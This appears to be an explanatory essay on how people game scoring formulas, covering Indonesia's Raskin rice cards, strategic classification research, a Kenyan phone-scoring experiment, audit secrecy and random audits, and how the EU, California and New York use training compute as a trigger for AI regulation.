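Households in Indonesia's subsidised rice programme, Raskin, knew too little about a benefit they had already qualified for. In 2012 the programme covered 17.5 million households, roughly the poorest 30% according to a proxy means test. Each could buy 15 kg of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. Village officials collected the rice, sold it to households and passed the money to the government.

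*Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2016) found that only 30% of eligible households knew they were on the official list. The government had explained the rules mostly to local officials. Of the eligible households, 83% wanted to buy more rice than they got, and most of these said officials had stopped them. Theft was hard to spot because officials also had legitimate reasons to depart from the rules. They could justify charging somewhat more because nobody reimbursed them for transport, and sharing the rice more widely because the list missed some poor families.

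In 378 of 572 villages, picked at random, the government posted cards to eligible households with their names and their monthly allowance of 15 kg. The table compares eligible households in the two groups of villages:

| | Official entitlement | Villages without cards | Villages with cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice bought per month | 15 kg | 5.3 kg | about 6.5 kg |
| Price per kg | Rp 1,600 | Rp 2,276 | about Rp 2,220 |
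| Monthly value of the subsidy | Rp 88,680 | Rp 28,605 | about Rp 36,060 |

Even after this 26% increase, eligible households received only about 41% of the subsidy they were entitled to. One reason is that many cards never arrived. Eligible households in card villages were only 30 percentage points more likely to have a card than those in other villages. Postmen often had to rely on village leaders to find people, and in several villages the cards were still in a drawer in the village head's office. If the cards helped only the households that received them, the effect on each was about three times the average.

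The researchers estimate that the amount of rice going missing fell by 33% to 58%, with wide margins of error. The extra rice did not come from ineligible households. The cards also did not hurt poor families that the official list had missed, which they might have done if village heads had been quietly correcting the formula's mistakes.

### Bargaining with the village head

A card gives a household no legal power it didn't already have. According to the researchers' bargaining model, it changes what the household will settle for. The official offers each household part of its subsidy, and the household either accepts or complains to a higher authority. It complains if

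expected value of complaining − cost of complaining > offer.

The expected value depends on how likely the household thinks it is to be on the list and how much it thinks it would get. The official knows the range of beliefs in the village but not what each household believes.

Suppose the full subsidy is Rp 90,000, complaining takes time and trouble worth Rp 20,000 to a household, and the official keeps nothing from a household that complains. Before the cards arrive, households' expectations are spread evenly between zero and Rp 80,000. If the official offers more, he keeps less from each household that accepts, but more households accept. His best offer is Rp 35,000, and 31% of households complain. Now suppose the cards shift expectations to between Rp 20,000 and Rp 90,000. His best offer rises to Rp 45,000, yet 36% complain. Households can therefore be better off and still protest more.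 Protests did increase in the card villages, though complaints were much rarer than in this example.

In the full model, households do not necessarily gain. Complaints also make the official more likely to lose his position, and an official who expects to lose it may take more while he can. The trial was needed to show which effect was stronger.

Other possible explanations are that officials took the cards as a sign that the central government was watching, or that households felt less ashamed to claim. Two variations in the trial help to separate these explanations from bargaining.

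In some villages, the government sent cards only to the poorest tenth of households but gave the official the full list of eligible households. The poorest gained as much as they did in other villages with cards, while eligible households without a card gained nothing. If the official had feared an inspection, he would have had a reason to treat all eligible households better.

Elsewhere the cards also stated the official price, which nearly doubled the gain. About 94% of the difference between the two kinds of card came from extra rice and only about 5% from a lower price. An official worried about breaking the rules would presumably have stopped overcharging. The extra rice makes sense if he was bargaining, because he can give more to one household that complains, while a price cut would be harder to limit to a few.

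The government also tried to increase monitoring directly by attaching coupons to some cards and requiring officials to collect the coupons and send them in. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the coupons mainly gave village heads an excuse to turn away ineligible households. Compared with plain cards, cards with coupons got eligible households no more rice, and more rice went missing. The central government never counted the coupons, so this doesn't show how officials would respond to real monitoring.

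Making the information public strengthened the effect. In about half the card villages, a facilitator put up posters with the names of eligible households and played an announcement over the mosque loudspeaker. In these villages, 21% of eligible households had seen the list, compared with 7% in villages without cards, and the gain in subsidy was nearly twice as large as with cards alone. More cards reached their owners, but that explains only part of the difference. People were also more likely to think that others had seen the list, which may have made it easier to complain together. The campaign cost only about an extra $1.40 per eligible household.

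The cards did not help households lower their scores, because they arrived after the government had decided who was eligible, and they stated the allowance without revealing the formula. In Georgia, a family can tell from its payment which band it is in, so the agency can't explain what a family is due without also showing it how much a lower score would be worth.

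## Publishing the formula, hiding it or making it harder to game

Gaming occurred in Georgia after families learned their scores, and in Colombia after officials learned the formula. An agency could respond by telling people as little as possible, by publishing the formula and accepting some gaming, or by changing the formula so that people gain less from gaming it.

Publishing the formula lets people spot mistakes in their own scores, lets outsiders check for bias, and helps firms near the cutoff plan for the duties they will face. But it also shows everyone which answers to change. Hiding the formula prevents this, at least for a while, but people can't contest a score they don't understand. Whether or not an agency publishes the formula, it can make it harder to game. This usually means giving less weight to traits that are easy to change. Those traits may be among the best predictors,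 so the score may become less accurate for people who would never have gamed it.

### How far a party shifts its indicator

A small model shows when gaming does damage. Suppose a party gains β for each unit of its indicator and pays c × a²/2 to shift the indicator by a units. The cost rises faster than the shift because the party makes the easiest changes first. Its net gain is

β × a − c × a²/2.

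At a shift of a, the next small step brings in β per unit and costs c × a per unit. The party stops when the two are equal, so

a = β/c.

If everyone has the same c, everyone shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. An agency that admits a fixed number of people admits the same ones as before, and an agency that uses a cutoff can move it by β/c. The effort is still wasted, since each party spends β²/(2c) on it.

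If c differs, the ranking can change. Take two loan applicants and a lender who prefers a higher indicator:

| | Indicator without gaming | Cost c | Indicator at β = 1 | Indicator at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 5.0 | 4 | 5.25 | 5.125 |
| Applicant B | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

At full weight, B overtakes A because B can shift by a whole unit and A by only a quarter of a unit. Halving the weight halves both shifts, which puts A back in front, and cuts the applicants' wasted effort by three quarters. But B still gains 0.375 on A, so it would still have overtaken A if they had started closer than that.

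Halving the weight must mean that the benefit responds half as strongly to the indicator. If an agency halves every weight in its formula and the cutoff too, nothing changes, because the same shift in the indicator still gets the same people past the cutoff.

### Why an indicator may deserve less weight than it predicts

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant then changes his data if he gains more from acceptance than he loses by making the change. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original data, so it has to account for these changes when choosing the rule.

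For example, suppose a loan is worth $100 to an applicant and each extra point on a credit score costs $10 to get. Anyone up to 10 points short of the cutoff will close the gap. A lender who wants people with a true score of at least 600 can set the cutoff at 610 and get exactly those people, but someone with a true score of 602 must spend $80 to get a loan he deserved anyway. The higher cutoff also selects the wrong people if applicants' costs differ. Someone who pays $5 a point can get the loan with a true score of 590, while someone who pays $20 a point is turned away with a true score of 604.

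Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change splits into two parts, one depending on where the person starts and the other on where he ends up. Without such a restriction, finding the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that probably no fast method can find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small adjustment would improve. Agencies therefore have to settle for simple rules that work reasonably well.

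Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a simple rule should give to an indicator that people can game. Each person in their model has a natural value of the indicator, which the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability, which plays the role of 1/c. In their main numerical example, both vary equally across people and are unrelated to each other. The average squared error of a rule with weight β is then

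error = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from making too little use of the indicator, and the second is the error from gaming. Four possible weights give these results:

| What the designer does | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the indicator | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses the weight with the smallest error | 0.59 | 0.29 |

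In this example, a designer who ignores gaming does no better than one who doesn't use the data at all. Re-estimating the weight as people respond removes most of the error. At a weight of 0.68, a regression on the gamed data yields the same weight, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. But the lower weight gives people less reason to game, which makes the data more informative and reduces the error further.

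The designer has to stick to the lower weight, which may be harder than finding it. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a new regression gives 0.74. An analyst who updates the formula will therefore report that the agency is underusing the indicator, and if the agency then raises the weight, the gaming returns. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank among many competitors can't underuse its data in this way. A tax or welfare agency has no competitors, so it can do so more easily.

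The advice has an exception when the people with the lowest natural values are also the best at gaming. Mild gaming then narrows the differences between people's indicators, and the best weight can be above 1 because a higher weight widens those differences again.

### Rules that reward real effort

In both models, every shift is pure gaming. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), instead consider an evaluator who wants people to respond, but only in the right way. In their example, a student can study, cheat on the exam or copy the homework. The teacher sees only the exam and homework marks and decides how much each counts.

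Suppose that an hour of study adds two points to both the exam and homework marks, an hour spent preparing to cheat adds three to the exam mark, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework mark. If only the exam counts, cheating earns three points an hour and studying earns two. If both count equally, studying earns four and either kind of cheating earns three, so studying is the student's best choice even if the teacher never catches anyone.

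This works because a student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to raise the two marks as much as one hour of study does. If cheating and copying each added five points an hour, 48 minutes in total would be enough, and no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that never penalises a higher mark can induce a given kind of effort, some weighted sum can induce it too.

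When no weights work, the evaluator needs another measurement or has to make cheating harder. For example, giving more weight to readings from the American air monitors that ran only on days known in advance would have increased the reward for both reducing pollution and shifting it to unmonitored days.

This also limits Frankel and Kartik's advice. Putting a high weight on a test makes students prepare more, and a college learns something useful from that effort if it cares about their ability to prepare as well as what they already knew. Frankel and Kartik find that their result can reverse if the designer cares enough about that ability.

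### Estimating gaming costs in Kenya

An agency can apply these models only if it knows how hard each indicator is to shift. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured this in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide how much to lend from the way a customer uses the phone. The researchers built a similar app that recorded calls, texts and other activity, but it paid cash rewards because financial regulations prevented them from making loans.

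The researchers first recorded what people did in weeks without any incentive. In other weeks, they offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as three shillings for every text sent. They then used the formula a = β/c to estimate the cost, c, by dividing the reward per action by the change in behaviour. The estimated c was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.59 for making a call, so the same reward per action changes the number of texts about 17 times as much as the number of calls. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, as the paper is now called, adds that some participants faced a deduction for each action instead of a reward.

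People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and this difference is what allows gaming to change the order of a ranking. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

The researchers then built two formulas for each of three outcomes: income, intelligence test score and overall phone activity. The standard formula used whatever best predicted the outcome in the weeks without incentives, while the adjusted formula used the estimated costs to allow for gaming. For income, the adjustment cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters, dropped received texts and added evening texts, but cut the weight on calls by only 13%.

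In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some were told only that. Others also saw the formula in words, with sliders that showed what they would earn by making more calls or sending fewer texts. The table gives the typical prediction error in dollars, measured as the root mean squared error across all three outcomes:

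| | Standard formula | Adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Published | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. The published adjusted formula had an error only 8% above that of the hidden standard formula. Its error was 13% above that of its own hidden version, but participants who saw no formula couldn't tell which one applied to them, so the difference between the two formulas in the top row can't come from gaming. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version, reports increases of 23% for the standard formula and 9.3% for the adjusted one. The standard error on the second figure is 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

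The experiment is good evidence that adjusting for gaming helps, but not that phone data can identify the rich or the poor. Even without gaming, the full set of calling and texting habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income. A welfare formula that weak would allocate benefits almost at random. The participants also had only a week at a time and small sums to gain, whereas borrowers and taxpayers can learn from each other for years.

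Before publishing a formula, an agency can estimate how much accuracy it would lose by doing so. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how hard it is for people to change the behavior being scored, and predicted from this that a published, adjusted income formula would have an error about 8% higher. When they tried it, the error was 13% higher. Regulators could ask for such an estimate when a company claims that it can't reveal its scoring rule. Asking people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards may be a cheaper way to measure how hard the behavior is to change. According to the model in the 2026 appendix, estimates made this way would achieve most of the improvement for income but none for intelligence, where there was little to gain.

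Many companies instead hide the formula and retrain it when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with an indicator that was very informative but easy to game. The designer needed more than a thousand successive formulas to approach the accuracy that the adjusted method reached immediately. When the designer used only the latest data each time, the weight on the indicator swung between high and low and never settled. They chose this simulation to show how retraining can fail, so it doesn't establish how often retraining fails in practice.

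### What secrecy protects

The IRS gives each individual tax return a score, known as DIF, that estimates how much an audit would likely change the tax due. The formula is secret, and federal law lets the agency withhold its standards for selecting returns if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The case for secrecy is strong but limited. A taxpayer who knew the formula could adjust a deduction until the score fell to a safe level.

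The Kenyan participants show how little people can do to game a formula they haven't seen. Those told only to act like a high earner made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though the changes were too small and variable to rule out chance. Indonesia's welfare formula is also opaque, but households there could at least guess at it from the census questions.

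Some parties can also learn more about a secret formula than others. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can compare the returns that the IRS audits with those it leaves alone, and sell what it learns. In the model, those clients then have a low c, while c stays high for everyone else. A partly leaked formula could therefore scramble the ranking more than a published one, which gives everyone the same information. Some of the difference in c would remain even after publication, because not everyone has the same means to act on that information.

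Secrecy can also create legal problems, as it did for the Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI could link 17 categories of personal data, including work, debts, housing and benefits, to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. In February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

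The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But without the model, it could not verify what SyRI did, and the people flagged could not defend themselves. The government had also used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and nobody outside the government could check whether the model was treating people there as suspects because of their income or background. The court considered a flag to have a significant effect on a person's private life, even though it led only to a possible investigation.

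The judgment concerned one law with several weak safeguards, so it doesn't make every secret audit score unlawful, and American courts don't apply the European Convention. But it does undermine the idea that a government can refuse every request for information by citing the risk of gaming. That risk is a reason to keep the exact weights from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a judge or an independent auditor, who isn't filing the benefit claims or tax returns being scored. An agency can also tell people which types of data it uses, and it can publish old formulas after replacing them if the new ones are different enough that the old ones don't help people game them.

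### Choosing some cases at random

Random selection is the only rule that an agency can publish in full without helping anyone avoid scrutiny, because no change to a tax return lowers the chance of a random audit. Random audits also show the agency what its formula has missed, which neither secrecy nor a better formula can do.

Return to the authority with 1,000 firms, 200 of which evade tax. Its rule selects 200 firms and catches 120 evaders, so 80 evaders are among the 800 firms it leaves alone, but the authority doesn't know this. It now audits 40 of those 800 at random:

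| | Firms | Audited | Evaders found | Estimated evaders in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the rule | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Not selected | 800 | 40 | 4 | 80 |

Each random audit represents 20 firms, so if the audits find four evaders, the estimate for the whole group is 80. The authority can then estimate its exclusion error as 80 out of 200, or 40%, and examine the four returns to see what the rule missed. The IRS's random research audits work this way.

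Forty audits give only a rough estimate. The number of evaders found will typically be off by about two, which puts the estimated exclusion error between 25% and 50%. If 20 more evaders learned to get under the cutoff, the authority would expect to find five evaders among its random cases instead of four. To distinguish that increase from chance, it would have to audit more firms or combine several years of results.

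Random audits are also less likely to catch an evader. Here, 10% of them do, compared with 60% of the audits that the rule selects, and the other 36 randomly chosen firms go through an audit that finds no evasion. Random audits don't deter much on their own either. If a firm's only risk is a 5% chance of a random audit, the fine would have to be 19 times the unpaid tax before evasion stopped paying on average. Random selection therefore works better as a supplement to a scoring rule than as a replacement.

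Some researchers would go further and make the decision partly random. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue that random allocation can improve accuracy and reduce what people spend on gaming. If the chance of approval rises gradually with the score, raising the score a little improves the chance only slightly. Björkegren and colleagues object that randomness defeats one of the main purposes of transparency, which is to let people know how the agency will judge them.

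The objection matters more for benefits than for audits. An honest firm audited at random loses some time, while a poor family that loses a lottery for benefits may go without food. A welfare ministry can use a lottery only to check its decisions, by revisiting a random sample of the families it rejected and admitting those that qualify.

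## Training compute as the trigger for AI regulation

A regulator of advanced AI wants to know whether a model could do large-scale harm, ideally before its training is finished. There are hardly any past cases of such harm, so the regulator can't fit a formula to them as a tax authority can to the results of its random audits. The European Union, the US federal government and California all chose training compute as the trigger for regulation. Compute is only loosely related to harm, but a developer can calculate it in a few minutes.

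### Why lawmakers count operations

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer has it repeatedly predict the next token (a small piece of text) and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes, called training compute, grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. Researchers have found that prediction error falls in a regular pattern, described by scaling laws, as training compute rises. Models with lower error are usually also better at practical tasks, including dangerous ones such as hacking.

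Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is currently the most suitable indicator for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. A developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model, so reducing the indicator usually reduces the risk too, which makes compute harder to game than most indicators. It is also easy to calculate, and developers know it in advance because they must plan and pay for runs on tens of thousands of chips. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its training data.

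Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They call their assumption about chip rental rather optimistic, and the figures exclude staff and earlier experiments.

They admit that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute predicts error, error predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors at different links were unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or 0.51, so compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. A proxy means test that weak would miss more than half of the poor. The task is easier for compute thresholds, which only have to separate a few giant models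 from thousands that may have used a thousandth as much compute.

Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter, as the California report by Bommasani and colleagues also suggests. A developer whose model passes the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model. The safeguards it ultimately needs should depend on the test results, and the developer should be able to drop early precautions that prove unnecessary. Similarly, American environmental regulators begin a full ecological risk assessment only after a contaminant's concentration passes a screening level.

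### Two worked estimates

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each training token. It does about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

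Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. The operations depend on the active parameters, so those are the ones to put in the formula:

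| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Compared with the EU line of 10^25 | 3.8 times the line | A third of the line |
| Compared with the American line of 10^26 | 38% of the line | 3% of the line |

The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure for the Llama model to RTR, an Austrian regulator. If the formula included all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, the result would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

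A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running for 60 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates can do this calculation without knowing anything about the model's design.

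### Cohere's objections

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) collects the main arguments against compute thresholds. Cohere builds language models, so it has a commercial stake in the rules, but its technical points don't depend on that stake.

Cohere first argues that compute does not equal capability. Better training data, better model designs and further training after the main run can all improve a model with little extra compute. Cohere cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters), which outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion). But Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text and Falcon on only 3.5 trillion, so they differ less in compute than in size. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, which is about five times as much compute for over 22 times as many parameters. The example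 still supports Cohere's argument, because the model trained with less compute performed better, but it does so less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

Cohere's second argument is that capability does not equal risk. A model that searches a historical archive can do less harm than a similar one that summarises hospital notes, and a weak model trained on toxic text can still produce toxic output. Cohere compares using a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage may power a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. Heim and Koessler agree that compute thresholds are no use against such risks. They think rules on discrimination in hiring, for instance, should depend on how a company uses AI, as the EU's rules on high-risk systems do.

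Cohere also raises practical objections to a fixed compute threshold. It asks how developers should count compute when several models work together, and points out that multilingual models need more compute for each language they cover, so a single threshold may burden them more. It also warns that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to try to stay below it. Developers' design choices affect the count, and a regulator who looks only at the total can't tell whether a developer made a choice for efficiency or because of the rule.

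Most of these objections are to using compute to decide which safeguards a model needs, which Heim and Koessler also oppose. But even an initial filter based on compute misses capable models that used little of it, and regulators may never examine those models.

### How the European rule works

The EU's AI Act deals with the two errors separately. Its target is what it calls systemic risk, which by definition comes only from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure:

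1. Before starting the main training run, the developer estimates the total compute the model will use.
2. If the estimate passes the line, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the figure and how it reached it. If not, the developer keeps monitoring the total, since later training may take the model over the line.
3. The developer may argue, with the notification, that its model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, that the model is not among the most advanced.
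4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The developer must meet the extra duties in the meantime, including testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

A developer can't avoid scrutiny by promising safeguards, because the European Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

Rebuttal corrects cases where the threshold covers a model it shouldn't. To correct the opposite error, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, data quality, capabilities and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

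The two corrections are unlikely to work equally well. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold knows the model and has a strong incentive to contest a mistaken classification. If the model is below the threshold, its developer has no reason to come forward, so the Commission or the panel has to find it without a notification.

#### What goes into the total

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the main run, known as pre-training. They argued that later training usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The Act counts cumulative compute instead, and the Commission's general rule is to include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

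| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that changes the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data (text written by a model for training), including samples thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters become part of this one | Training a parent model that this one learns from, or a reward model that grades its answers |
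| | Research experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |

The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean a range of 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it above the threshold. For a model close to the threshold, even an honest estimate may not show whether it is above or below.

A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission based it on the compute that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, when its reference examples still included research models from universities and non-profits. It later removed these models as unrepresentative, so the choice of comparison group helped set the threshold. A model above the threshold still does not count as general-purpose if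 it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

The guidelines state how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, not those for general-purpose models.

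### Which way the line should move

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the training compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without revising the whole Act.

Governments began asking for a higher threshold almost immediately. France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Those criteria matter most for models below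 the threshold. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the existing one within months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls the existing threshold outdated.

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold. Better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But chips also become cheaper. The amount of compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost roughly half as much by late 2026. More small companies could then afford to train models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Regulators may also learn that models of a certain size are harmless and raise the threshold to stop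 examining them.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on which models it is meant to capture. The largest training runs grew about fourfold a year up to 2024, when Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If that pace had continued, that range would be roughly 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. The Act defines its target relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission says it does not regard the target as a fixed level of ability, so a threshold that follows this definition has to rise as those models use more compute.

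A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, even if better models exist by then. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger should lower the compute threshold as training methods improve, unless society has meanwhile become better at defending itself. If the threshold is set relative to the most advanced models, the EU could stop treating a model as a systemic risk even though it is as dangerous as before.

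### California and New York

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models above it and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. After President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, regulation shifted to the states.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in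 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for such models. The governor agreed to sign the Act with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

A few invented companies show how differently the rules select:

| Company | Largest model | Revenue last year | EU extra duties | California's heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
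| Established AI developer | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| New company with rich investors and few customers | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Yes | No |
| Large software firm with a mid-sized model | 4 × 10^25 | $20 billion | Yes | No |
| Efficient small developer | 4 × 10^24 | $300 million | Only if the Commission designates it | No |

(The EU column assumes that each company offers its model in Europe and has not successfully contested its classification.)

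A revenue test protects firms that can't afford much compliance work, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The new company in the second row may have one of the most powerful models in the world. California still requires it to publish some information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If its product succeeds, the heavier duties will apply a year later, because the test is based on the previous year's revenue.

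Because the revenue test counts affiliates, an owner can't avoid it by splitting a business in two, as some owners did in Spain. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to these definitions every year from 2027. It can't change them itself, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold.

### What the count misses

Compute was a better indicator when lawmakers chose it than it is now. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Epoch's analysis describes how other uses of compute have since become more important. Epoch wrote the analysis with policy staff from Google DeepMind, which is itself an AI developer.

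**Reasoning training** is the most important of these. After pre-training, the developer rewards the model for working through problems step by step and reaching the right answer. Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed very little. Training alone doesn't account for the whole gain, because o1 also reasons for longer when it answers.

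DeepSeek is a clearer case because it publishes more. Its R1-Zero model is the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 after 8,000 steps of reasoning training, during which its score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch, this training added only about a fifth to the compute. That would raise the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations, well below the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which had no comparable reasoning training, used almost four times the threshold.

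A cumulative count may partly correct this weakness as reasoning training grows. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. No company can sustain the faster rate for long, but if reasoning training becomes a large share of total compute, models that rely on it will cross the threshold too. The count that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, which is limited to pre-training, would miss them.

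**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In an early example, the student kept 97% of the teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Much of what the student can do comes from the teacher's training compute, which the Commission doesn't include in the student's total. That total is therefore a poor measure of the student's abilities. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving the teacher's compute out, because one teacher may have many students, and counting it in full for each would give small, weak models very large totals.

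**Synthetic data** raises a similar problem. Generating synthetic text to train Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, though Epoch calls this an extreme case. Biden's order did not count such compute, but the EU does if the data are private. Epoch notes that developers now use models for much more than writing text, such as checking data quality and building practice tasks with tools and grading rules, and the compute for these uses is harder to include in any count.

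**Computation at use** falls outside all of these laws' totals. A model can do more when it computes for longer before answering, searches the web or runs the code it writes, but none of this changes its training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to tools. A developer can improve such tools long after training ends, whether or not the model crossed the compute threshold.

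As a result, a newer and better model can have used less training compute than an older one. Epoch concluded in another analysis in 2025 that this was probably true of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier and was less capable. More training compute therefore no longer reliably indicates a stronger model, even within one company. This doesn't necessarily matter for the EU rule, since both models are very likely above its 10^25 threshold and the rule treats all models above it alike. It would matter more for a threshold that fell between the two.

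Outsiders cannot easily check whether this has become common. The public lacks reliable estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers do not release the parameters or describe the training in detail. The best documented cases are open models and models from 2025 or earlier, so researchers know least about how well compute works as a trigger for the models that regulators care about most.

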